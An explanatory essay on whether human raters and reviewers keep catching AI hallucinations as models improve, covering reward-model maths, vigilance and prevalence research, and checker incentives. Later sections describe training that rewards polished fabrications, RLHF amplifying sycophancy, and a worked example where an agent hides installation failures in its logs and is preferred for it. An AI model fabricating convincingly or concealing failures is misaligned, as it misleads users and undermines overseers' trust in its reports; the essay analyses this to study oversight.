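# Does human feedback still catch AI hallucinations as models improve?

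## How human feedback is supposed to catch hallucinations

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a generative AI model presents as fact. Examples include an invented court case, a wrong date, or a detail in a summary that the original article lacks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce hallucinations in the same fluent prose as everything else. Developers and their customers rely heavily on people to find these errors. During training, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they pay raters to compare or grade a model's answers, then adjust the model towards the answers that raters prefer. Once a model is in use, organisations have reviewers check its output before anyone acts on it.

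Both arrangements work only if somebody notices the false statement. An unnoticed error gets past the reviewer, and training doesn't penalize it. Two rates therefore matter. The error rate is the share of a model's answers that contain a hallucination. The detection rate is the share of those hallucinations that the person checking notices, and the miss rate is the share they don't. Better models have a lower error rate, but researchers disagree about whether the detection rate falls too.

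### What counts as a hallucination

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. A faithfulness hallucination is any output that is inconsistent with the source the user supplied, even if the output is true. A factuality hallucination is any false claim about the world, whatever the source contains. For example, if an article misprints a date, a summary that silently corrects it contains only a faithfulness hallucination, while a summary that repeats the misprint contains only a factuality hallucination.

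A second pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, divides hallucinations slightly differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the distinction with an article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary claiming that the FDA rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the article. A summary adding that China had started testing a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the article neither supports nor refutes that claim.

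Researchers do not agree on how to define hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for measuring hallucination, defines the extrinsic kind as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and criticises earlier surveys for conflating hallucination with factual error. By that definition, an outdated statement that matches the training data is not a hallucination. It is still false, though, and that matters to anyone relying on the answer, so a broad definition that includes factual errors better suits a discussion of human checking.

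Contradictions of a supplied source are often easier to detect than false claims about the world, according to *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), because a checker can compare the output with the source. If the document places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary places it in Rome, the checker needs only those two texts to find the contradiction. Checking a claim about the world requires some outside authority, according to the survey of definitions in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). A human checker must therefore already know the answer or look it up.

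### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model trained to predict text, into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers have since added much to the method, including rewards that a program computes by checking an answer against a known result, but they still use human judgement in much the same way.

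OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts (the questions or instructions that a user types). OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, and the result was the starting model. For each of some 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so a contractor only has to read a prompt once to provide many comparisons.

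An earlier OpenAI project asked raters to score answers, which would seem to give more information than ranking them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that two good raters would often use the scale differently, and that scores drifted during training as raters got used to the changing model. Comparisons avoid the drift but provide no absolute standard. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives, and that sometimes every answer is wrong. If both answers in a pair contain the same false date, the rater's choice between them carries no information about the date.

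The next step is to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. It assigns each answer a number, the reward r. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing through by exp(r(A)) gives an equivalent form:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

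The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the chance is even. If A's reward is 1 higher, raters are predicted to pick A about 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, about 88%. To fit the model, developers minimise the average of −log P over the comparisons, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these predictions unchanged, so the reward has no fixed zero point that could stand for "true".

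Developers then train the language model itself to earn high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those the raters saw, and a language model that moves far from its starting point will produce answers that the reward model scores unreliably. The penalty also stops the language model from repeating a few high-scoring replies.

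This objective has an exact solution. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and p(y) for the probability after training. Each answer then has a net value of r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y)), its reward minus the price of having moved it. At the optimum this net value must be equal for all answers, since otherwise shifting some probability from a low-value answer to a high-value one would improve the total. Solving for p(y) gives

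p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows what the procedure aims at. Direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduce, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly; it aims at the same optimum.

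The formula can be used to work out how rater inattention affects the fitted reward. In an invented example, a prompt has two possible answers, identical except that one contains a wrong date, and the starting model gives each half the time. Raters who notice the wrong date prefer the correct answer, and those who miss it choose either answer with equal probability. With a detection rate of d, the correct answer wins (1 + d)/2 of the comparisons, and the fitted reward gap is log((1 + d)/(1 − d)).

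| Detection rate | Correct answer wins | Wrong answers after training, β = 1 | Wrong answers after training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 70% | 30% | 15.5% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If raters sometimes catch the error, a developer can compensate for their inattention by lowering β, which means optimising harder. If they never catch it, the two answers earn equal reward, and changing β cannot make the model favour the correct one. Optimising harder also enlarges every other difference in reward, including the mistaken ones. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow when a developer optimises against it. It is also optimistic to assume that raters who miss the wrong date choose by coin toss. If the answer with the wrong date reads better, they will favour it, and the gap in reward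 will shrink or reverse.

In practice, raters rank answers on truthfulness together with everything else they care about. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they labelled training data, and reversed that priority only for the final evaluation. The contractors also ticked a box when an answer contained a hallucination, but Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model only on the rankings. A falsehood that a contractor noticed could therefore affect training only by lowering the answer's rank.

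The recipe reduced hallucination. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That comparison covers the whole recipe, including the answers that contractors wrote by hand, so it does not isolate the effect of the rankings. Contractors flagged hallucinations by ticking a box, so both figures count only the ones they noticed.

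### Who might notice an error

Paid raters influence training most directly. They see a prompt, some answers to it and written instructions. Because they did not write the prompt, they may misjudge what the user wanted, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't bear the consequences of a wrong answer.

Raters have little time for each judgment. OpenAI kept detailed timings when raters judged summaries of book passages, and *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) estimates 2.5 minutes to read the passage and 1.5 minutes for each comparison. Raters typically made three comparisons per passage, so each comparison took a little over two minutes, including about 0.8 minutes of reading. These raters had the source in front of them. A rater can check much less in two minutes when the claim concerns case law or pharmacology and they have to find a source first.

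Developers often collect only one rater's verdict per comparison. In the data behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project on summaries of online posts, raters agreed with one another 72% of the time. Taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the project usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. These figures measure how consistent raters' preferences are, and they are a poor guide to how well raters detect errors, because two raters who miss the same false date can still agree.

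The second group is much larger. Many applications let ordinary users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and some occasionally show two answers side by side and ask which is better. Users know what they meant to ask, which paid raters have to guess. But people often ask a chatbot a question because they do not know the answer, so they are badly placed to spot a false one. Nobody sets aside time for them to check, and pressing the button is optional. A thumbs-down is also hard to interpret because it may mean that the answer was false or merely too long.

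Lambert writes that, depending on the application, some developers train on users' votes, while others use them only to evaluate one model against another. Some training methods can use a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down without a second answer to compare. The votes are still noisy. Lambert reproduces a pair of answers that ChatGPT once asked him to compare, and they are very close in content.

Reviewers check a deployed model's output before it goes to a client, a court or a patient's file. They may have the case documents, professional training and a personal stake in getting it right, so in principle they are the best equipped to catch a hallucination. How much time they have to check depends on their employer, who may well have bought the model to save time.

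People who check a model's output as part of their own work are the furthest removed from its training. A lawyer who strikes an invented precedent from a draft fixes the draft, but the model doesn't change unless the firm reports the correction and the developer trains on it. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took prompts from people trying out its models on a test page and left out data from customers who had built the models into their own products, so reviewers working for those customers could have caught every error without any of their corrections reaching the training data.

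Developers now get preference data from both people and AI graders, which are models that score other models' answers in place of a human rater. The share that comes from each is not public, and Lambert describes it as unknown for the latest models.

### The number of missed errors and the share

Lambert explains that preference data is most useful when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so developers keep collecting new comparisons as the model changes. Raters therefore see fewer errors as the model improves, as do reviewers when their employer upgrades to a better model.

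In an invented example, an older model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. A newer model also gives 1,000 answers, only 20 of them wrong, but reviewers catch just 40% of the errors, perhaps because they have come to expect good answers.

| Per 1,000 answers | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 160 | 8 |
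| Errors missed | 40 | 12 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 60% |

People checking the answers miss 12 of the newer model's errors, compared with 40 of the older model's. If they discard every wrong answer they catch and keep the rest, about 1.2% of the newer model's remaining answers are wrong, compared with about 4.8% of the older model's. Anyone who relies on the answers is better off with the newer model, even though the checkers miss 60% of its errors and only 20% of the older model's.

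The general relation is a simple product:

escaped errors per answer = error rate × miss rate

This is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 for the older model and 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012 for the newer one. The product fell because the error rate fell by a factor of ten while the miss rate tripled. Escaped errors rise only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. That cannot happen in this example, because the miss rate would have to grow more than tenfold from 20%, and it cannot exceed 100%. Even if people stopped checking altogether, 20 errors would escape, half as many as before.

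If the newer model improves less, its users can end up worse off. Suppose it gets 100 answers wrong instead of 20, and people catch half of them. Then 50 errors escape, compared with 40 for the older model, even though the newer model has half the error rate. The product measures errors per answer, so the total also rises with the number of answers. An organisation that trusts the newer model enough to run 4,000 answers through it lets 48 errors past, up from 40. These calculations treat all errors as equally bad, but in a hospital some errors do more harm than others.

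The row for errors caught is the one that matters for training, because each caught error can inform a correction. That number drops from 160 to 8, mostly because the newer model makes fewer errors. Even with detection still at 80%, it would yield only 16 caught errors, and lower detection halves that. To gather 160 caught errors from the newer model, a developer would have to pay for checks on 20,000 answers, or 10,000 if people were still as attentive as before.

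The share of errors people catch also matters to anyone who uses human reports to measure progress. In the example, caught errors fall twentyfold while actual errors fall tenfold, so the newer model looks better than it is. A developer who sees 8 reported errors and assumes people still catch 80% will conclude that the model made 10, when it made 20.

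## The view that people stop checking when errors become rare

In the last section's example, reviewers caught 80% of an older model's errors but only 40% of a newer model's. That drop was an assumption, but research in psychology and economics gives reasons to expect a similar one, even if the newer model's errors are no harder to spot. On this view, reliability alone can lower the catch rate, because people who rarely see errors watch less closely, need more evidence before they object, and gain less from checking.

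### Long watches and trusted machines

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built. Observers watched a line like a clock hand move around in steps and had to report its rare double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

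Mackworth reduced or removed the decline by interrupting the watch with a telephone call, giving observers a half-hour break, or telling them how well they were doing. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. Simply telling reviewers of AI output to be careful may be equally ineffective.

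The vigilance decrement depends on time spent watching, so it does not by itself explain why people would check a better model less. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun tested the effect of rarity in the 1960s, in an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe. Observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger than the rest. The share of such rows ranged from 2% to 36%. When the larger disks were rarer, observers reported a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. Observers also became a little more reluctant to report a larger disk as the session went on, especially when the larger disks were rare.

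Unlike Mackworth's observers, who only had to watch, most people who use automation have other work to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of how they divide their attention. Automation complacency, which means checking a system less because it has usually been right, arises when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For instance, a lawyer with a deadline may work on a brief's argument without checking the citations a chatbot supplied, because the last fifty were fine. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

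Parasuraman and Manzey also cover automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on a decision aid and so overlook problems it failed to flag or follow its wrong advice. Neither training nor instructions prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey trace both complacency and automation bias largely to where people direct their attention, so a person may know how to spot an error and still miss it.

### Why people miss a larger share of rare errors

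*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) addresses searches such as checking luggage for knives or mammograms for tumours, where people can look at a still image for as long as they like but almost never find a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that lowering the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% in the 2005 experiment raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. This is called the prevalence effect. Searchers would still miss fewer targets in total when targets were rare, about 3 per 1,000 images compared with 35.

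Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, explains how this can happen to a checker whose eyesight and skill have not changed. Suppose a number x measures how suspicious each answer seems to the checker. It follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for correct answers and d′ (pronounced "d-prime") for wrong ones. d′ is the checker's sensitivity, and a larger d′ means that wrong answers stand out more. The curves overlap, so some correct answers seem more suspicious than some wrong ones. The checker has to choose a threshold, which psychologists call the criterion, and object to every answer above it.

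Where should the threshold go? An impression of x is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a given wrong answer as from a given correct one. If p is the error rate, the odds that the answer is wrong are that number multiplied by p/(1 − p). A checker who regards a missed error and a false alarm as equally costly should object when those odds exceed one, which gives

threshold = d′/2 + log((1 − p)/p)/d′

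The detection rate is then the share of the wrong-answer curve that lies above the threshold. As errors become rarer, log((1 − p)/p) grows and the threshold rises. With d′ = 2, the best possible checker performs as follows:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Detection rate | Errors missed per 1,000 answers | Correct answers flagged per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 79 | 79 |
| 20% | 62% | 76 | 36 |
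| 10% | 46% | 54 | 16 |
| 2% | 17% | 17 | 2 |

The detection rate falls from 84% to 17% even though the checker makes the fewest possible mistakes at every error rate. A checker who kept the original threshold when only 2% of answers were wrong would catch 17 of the 20 errors in 1,000 answers, but would also flag about 155 correct answers. Raising the threshold adds 14 misses but removes over 150 false alarms. The table also shows that users of a better model can miss nearly as many errors as before. When the share of wrong answers drops from 50% to 20%, missed errors only fall from 79 to 76, because most of the benefit is fewer false alarms.

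These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed error is 49 times as bad, the best threshold at an error rate of 2% returns to where it was at 50%, and the detection rate goes back to 84%. In medicine or law, a miss may well be that much worse. The low detection rate is therefore avoidable if the employer tolerates many false alarms and the checker cares as much about misses as the employer does.

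Actual searchers behave much as the model predicts. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which targets were rare and searches in which they appeared about half the time. Rarity made searchers more reluctant to report a target by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their sensitivity changed by 0.13 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The 1.8 figure may be too high, since smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Usable data were also missing for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

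The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe's group tried, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. Only one method helped searchers find more of the rare targets. It gave them short bursts of trials in which targets were common and they learned whether they were right. It also led to more false alarms, as would happen if searchers needed less evidence to report a target.

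Some of the misses in these experiments may occur because searchers who press "no target" hundreds of times in a row get fast at it and sometimes press the key before they can stop themselves. In Fleck and Mitroff (2007), *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, people who could correct their last response avoided many of the misses. Misses of this kind matter less for text, because a reviewer can usually go back to an earlier paragraph. However, they are unlikely to explain the whole effect. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the prevalence effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

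A newer explanation is that people's minds wander more when they rarely find anything. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that searchers disengage from the task and miss whatever appears in the meantime. This is hard to distinguish from a higher threshold for reporting a target because, as Klein and Feltmate point out, someone who has stopped paying attention also reports fewer real targets and raises fewer false alarms. The difference matters to an employer because telling checkers that misses have serious consequences could lower their threshold, but it would not help much if they weren't reading.

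A particular kind of error can also be rare, even when errors overall are more common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to see, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model with an error rate of 2% might invent a drug dose only once in several thousand answers, and a checker who has learned to look for wrong dates could be unprepared for it.

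### What it costs to keep people checking

The economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, reach a similar conclusion without assuming any limit on attention. They call their result the human-AI contracting paradox. Checking takes effort, and an employer usually cannot see how much effort a checker puts in. If the employer pays for accurate results, a checker can earn most of the money by approving whatever the model produces, and this strategy earns more as the model improves.

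Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out a model from which the simplest case follows in a few lines. An AI system gets a task wrong with probability p. A checker who puts in effort e, on a scale from 0 to 1, corrects a wrong output with probability e, at a personal cost of e²/2. The final output is correct with probability 1 − p + pe. If the employer pays R for each correct output, the checker's expected gain is

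R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

A little extra effort raises expected pay at a rate of Rp and raises the cost at a rate of e. The checker stops when the two are equal, at

e = Rp

To keep effort at 0.5, so that the checker corrects half of the errors, the employer must set R = 0.5/p. R is then 2.5 when the system gets 20% of tasks wrong and 50 when it gets 1% wrong, although the effort costs the checker only 0.125 in either case. Nearly all of the extra money pays for outputs that were already correct. The employer spends 22.5 per corrected error when p = 0.2 and 9,950 when p = 0.01. If the employer leaves R at 2.5 when the error rate falls to 1%, effort drops to 0.025 and the checker corrects only one error in 40.

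Yin and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond these formulas. Their first theorem covers pay that is linear in the number of correct outputs and checkers who are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average pay. To sustain effort above any fixed level, the employer must offer expected pay of at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on the level. Random spot checks do not lower this minimum, because an employer who pays only for correct outputs on a random tenth of the tasks must make the reward on each of those tasks ten times as large.

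The second theorem covers any rule that bases pay on which outputs were correct and never pays less for more correct outputs, including bonuses for overall accuracy and pay for agreeing with other workers. It also allows for risk-averse checkers. Expected pay must still grow without limit as p approaches zero, but the guaranteed growth is much slower. For a risk-neutral checker, the minimum is proportional to log(1/p), which less than triples between p = 0.2 and p = 0.01, whereas 1/p grows twentyfold.

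Both theorems assume that the checker knows p, that full effort catches every error, and that additional effort becomes no easier and no more productive as the checker works harder. They also assume that pay for a task is never negative, which rules out fines. Suppose p = 0.01 and the employer pays a flat fee of 0.5 per task but fines the checker 50 for each error that gets through. The checker again chooses an effort of 0.5, because avoiding a fine of 50 is worth as much as earning a reward of 50. The expected fine is only 0.25 per task. The fine would have to grow as errors became rarer, but the employer's costs would not grow with it.

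Few raters would accept a job in which one mistake could cost them a hundred times the fee. Professionals accept risks closer to this, since a court can sanction a lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing. The theorems therefore apply better to paid raters than to reviewers who could lose a licence or a reputation.

The proof of the second theorem also requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every error rate, whereas an employer who knows the current rate can design a rule for it. For example, suppose p = 0.01 and the employer pays a bonus of about 82 for each error-free batch of 100 outputs and nothing otherwise. The checker's best choice is again an effort of 0.5, but expected pay is about 0.50 per output, compared with 49.75 under the simple rule. If p falls to 0.0001 and the batch size stays the same, however, expected pay returns to about 50 per output, even if the employer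 adjusts the bonus. Someone also has to establish whether all 100 outputs are correct, which is the checker's job.

Firms might respond by giving up on human checking. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarizing Bastani and Cachon's research, says a rational manager might limit or delay the use of advanced AI, rely on it without human checks and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Yin and colleagues instead propose paying for performance on sentinel items, which are tasks where the employer has deliberately inserted an AI error.

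The theory predicts what a self-interested checker would do, but people may behave differently out of pride or habit. Some evidence supports the theory. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that people put in less effort when they see a confident AI prediction. These participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, so blind trust does not explain why they worked less. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters tests more directly whether people put in less effort when a system is better.

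### From radar screens to chatbot answers

Most of this psychology research studied people who watched displays or searched pictures. Raters in RLHF instead judge every pair of answers they are given, so they are not waiting for a rare event.

The vigilance decrement is the weakest part of the case against human feedback. A false statement stays on the page until the reader moves on, whereas the double jump in Mackworth's test was gone in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance tasks and medical screening. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded by the early 1970s that observers show no decrement when signals are not transient. Mackworth's curve fits someone who watches an automated system at work and has to step in when it goes wrong. Raters may still get tired or bored, but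 the curve is not a good guide to how quickly.

Complacency is a more serious concern for reviewers than for raters. Reviewers use the same system every day, see that it is usually right, and have other things to do, which are the conditions that Parasuraman and Manzey describe. Raters' whole job is to compare answers, but in each comparison they have to divide their attention between checking facts and judging tone, completeness and whether the answer followed the instructions. They could plausibly neglect the facts in the same way, but this is an extrapolation from people who were supervising machines.

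The prevalence effect applies directly to any decision to accept or reject a single answer. Most reviewing involves such decisions, and OpenAI's contractors made one each time they decided whether to tick a box for a hallucination.

Choosing between two answers is different, because it does not need a threshold. The rater can simply pick whichever answer seems less suspicious. If one answer is wrong, the other is right and they are otherwise equal, signal detection theory gives

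P(rater picks the correct answer) = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With d′ = 2 this is 92%, however rare wrong answers are in general. In the last section's formula, where raters who miss an error choose at random, it corresponds to a detection rate of 84%. A rater could thus remain as useful as before while a reviewer with the same sensitivity dropped from 84% to 17%.

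Few pairs are otherwise equal, however. Suppose one answer reads better but seems as suspect to the rater as a typical wrong answer does (x = 2). If half of all answers are wrong, the chance that this one is wrong is 88%. If only 2% are wrong, the chance is 13%, and a sensible rater might well choose it because it reads better. If the answer is in fact wrong, the rater has discounted a justified suspicion because errors are rare, and the reward model learns to favour the wrong answer. The rater is also less likely to look the claim up when errors are rare, because most such searches would find that the answer was fine.

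In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the prevalence effect was also larger, by almost one standard deviation, when experimenters told searchers after each trial whether they had been right. In the studies that tested searches without feedback, people looking for road hazards or cancerous blood cells did not show the effect. In some sorting tasks, withholding feedback reversed it, and people counted more borderline cases as examples of a category as that category became rarer. Raters can seldom get feedback on every judgement, because a developer who already knew which answers were false would have little need to ask them. The laboratory figures therefore probably overstate how far raters' thresholds move, and some raters may become stricter as answers improve.

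The incentive argument is the easiest to apply to human feedback, because it depends only on how often checking changes the outcome. If 20% of answers are wrong and errors occur independently, 32% of pairs contain exactly one wrong answer. At an error rate of 2%, only about 4% do. A rater who earns more for choosing the correct answer therefore gains about an eighth as much from looking up facts. Paying raters to agree with one another does not solve this, since the second theorem covers such schemes. But if a developer pays a flat fee per comparison and never audits the results, raters have no financial reason to look anything up at either error rate, so any decline in checking must come from what they have learned to expect.

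## The view that training rewards the errors people miss

Raters can catch a smaller share of errors as training proceeds, even if they are as skilled and careful as before. They may approve a false answer if they don't notice that it is false, so training suppresses the fabrications they catch but can make the ones they miss more common.

### An example with three answers

In a hypothetical example, a user asks which court case settled an obscure point of law, and the model does not know. It may admit that, or it may make up a case. The made-up case may be clumsy, with a decision date before the court existed, or convincing, with plausible parties, a plausible year and a properly formatted citation.

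Suppose raters reject every fabrication they notice and approve the rest. They notice 90% of clumsy fabrications and 30% of polished ones, so they approve 10% of the clumsy ones and 70% of the polished ones. They approve only 30% of admissions of ignorance, because these don't help the user. Let an answer's reward be the share of raters who approve it, and let β = 0.2. An answer's probability after training is then proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β), by the formula in the first section.

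| Answer | Before training | Reward | exp(reward/0.2) | Product | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 50% | 0.3 | 4.48 | 2.24 | 24% |
| Fabricates clumsily | 30% | 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.49 | 5% |
| Fabricates with polish | 20% | 0.7 | 33.12 | 6.62 | 71% |

The products sum to 9.36, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Polished fabrication scores 0.4 higher than an admission of ignorance, so training multiplies the ratio of the first to the second by exp(0.4/0.2), or about 7.4.

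Raters still catch 90% of clumsy fabrications and 30% of polished ones. But polished fabrications have grown from 40% to 93% of all fabrications, so raters now catch about 34% of fabrications overall, down from 66%. Errors that get past the raters rise from 17% to 50% of answers.

A developer who saw only the raters' judgments would think that training had worked, because average approval rises from 32% to 57% and the share of answers flagged for a fabrication falls from 33% to 26%. But the share that actually contains one rises from 50% to 76%. OpenAI relied on such flags to measure hallucination in InstructGPT, although its contractors had the source text, so flags were less likely to fall while fabrications rose.

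Optimising harder makes the problem worse when the polished fabrication gets the higher reward, as it does here. Halving β to 0.1 raises the fabrication's share to 95%, and so does repeating the same training from the new model. In the first section's example of the wrong date, a lower β compensated for raters' inattention because the correct answer still got the higher reward.

Raters' attention still matters a great deal. In the next table, only the share of polished fabrications caught by raters varies, and β stays at 0.2.

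| Polished fabrications caught | All fabrications, before → after | Detection rate, before → after | Errors missed per 1,000 answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% → 27% | 90% → 90% | 50 → 27 |
| 60% | 50% → 47% | 78% → 68% | 110 → 152 |
| 50% | 50% → 57% | 74% → 57% | 130 → 245 |
| 30% | 50% → 76% | 66% → 34% | 170 → 501 |

If raters catch 90% of both kinds, the same training cuts fabrication nearly in half. If they catch 60%, the model fabricates slightly less than before, but raters miss more errors. Below about 57%, training increases fabrication.

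The argument about complacency applies to raters too. Unlike a reviewer's lapse, which lets one error through, raters' lapses change the answers that every user gets. If raters relax and catch 50% of polished fabrications instead of 60%, the trained model fabricates in 57% of its answers instead of 47%.

### When training amplifies a fault

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule that covers this example. Take any behaviour that an answer either shows or does not show, and let p be its probability under the starting model. At the optimum, training changes that probability by

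p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the answers that show the behaviour, m₀ is the average over the rest, and Z is the total of the products, as before. For fabrication in the first table, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (14.24 − 4.48)/9.36 = 0.26, which is the rise from 50% to 76%.

A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. Because these are averages of exponentials, they depend mostly on the best-rewarded answers. When raters catch half of the polished fabrications, they approve 26% of fabrications overall and 30% of admissions of ignorance, yet training still raises fabrication to 57%. Raters who favour honesty on average can train a model to fabricate if they approve one kind of fabrication often enough. If β were large, so that training changed the model very little, only the average rewards would matter and fabrication would fall slightly.

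Shapira and colleagues apply the rule to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They trace it to a systematic preference among raters, which optimisation amplifies but does not create. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may hold the false belief. If so, thumbs-up votes from users would be a riskier training signal than independent raters' judgements.

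### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Raters can read an answer without being able to tell whether it is true. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a closely related problem, in which people give feedback on events they only partly observe. For instance, a user may rate a chatbot's reply without seeing the web pages it drew on.

In their model, everything the AI system does has a true value to the human. The human sees some of it, forms a belief about the rest, and judges it by the value they expect given that belief, called the apparent value. If the same events always look the same and the developer collects unlimited comparisons, the reward fitted to them equals the apparent value plus a constant. RLHF then selects the behaviour with the highest average apparent value, which may not have the highest true value.

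Two measures describe how wrong the human is. Overestimation is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, and underestimation is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures, each relative to a reference behaviour:

- **Deceptive inflation:** average overestimation is higher than under the reference behaviour, and so is average apparent value.
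- **Overjustification:** average underestimation is lower than under the reference behaviour, and so is average true value.

Their main theorem compares the behaviour RLHF selects with the truly best behaviour. If the selected behaviour is not truly best, and RLHF would not have selected the truly best one, the selected behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that apparent value minus true value always equals overestimation minus underestimation. The selected behaviour has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one, so the difference between the two values is larger, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

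Lang and colleagues illustrate inflation with an AI agent that installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The user sees only a log. If the agent suppresses error messages, a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. Success is worth 11 to the user, stopping after the drivers is worth 1, and an openly reported failure is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r is how much the user minds the concealment.

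Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and r = 5. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried. Such a log has an apparent value of 0.2 × (−9) + 0.8 × 1 = −1.

| | Agent reports failures | Agent hides failures |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a success | 11 | 11 |
| True value of a failure | −4 | −9 |
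| Apparent value of a failure | −4 | −1 |
| Average true value | 3.5 | 1 |
| Average apparent value | 3.5 | 5 |

In this example, RLHF selects the agent that hides its failures. It does so whenever the user's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), where r measures how much the user minds concealment in itself. Here r is 5, so the threshold is 50%. If r were 0, RLHF would select the hiding agent at any level of suspicion short of certainty.

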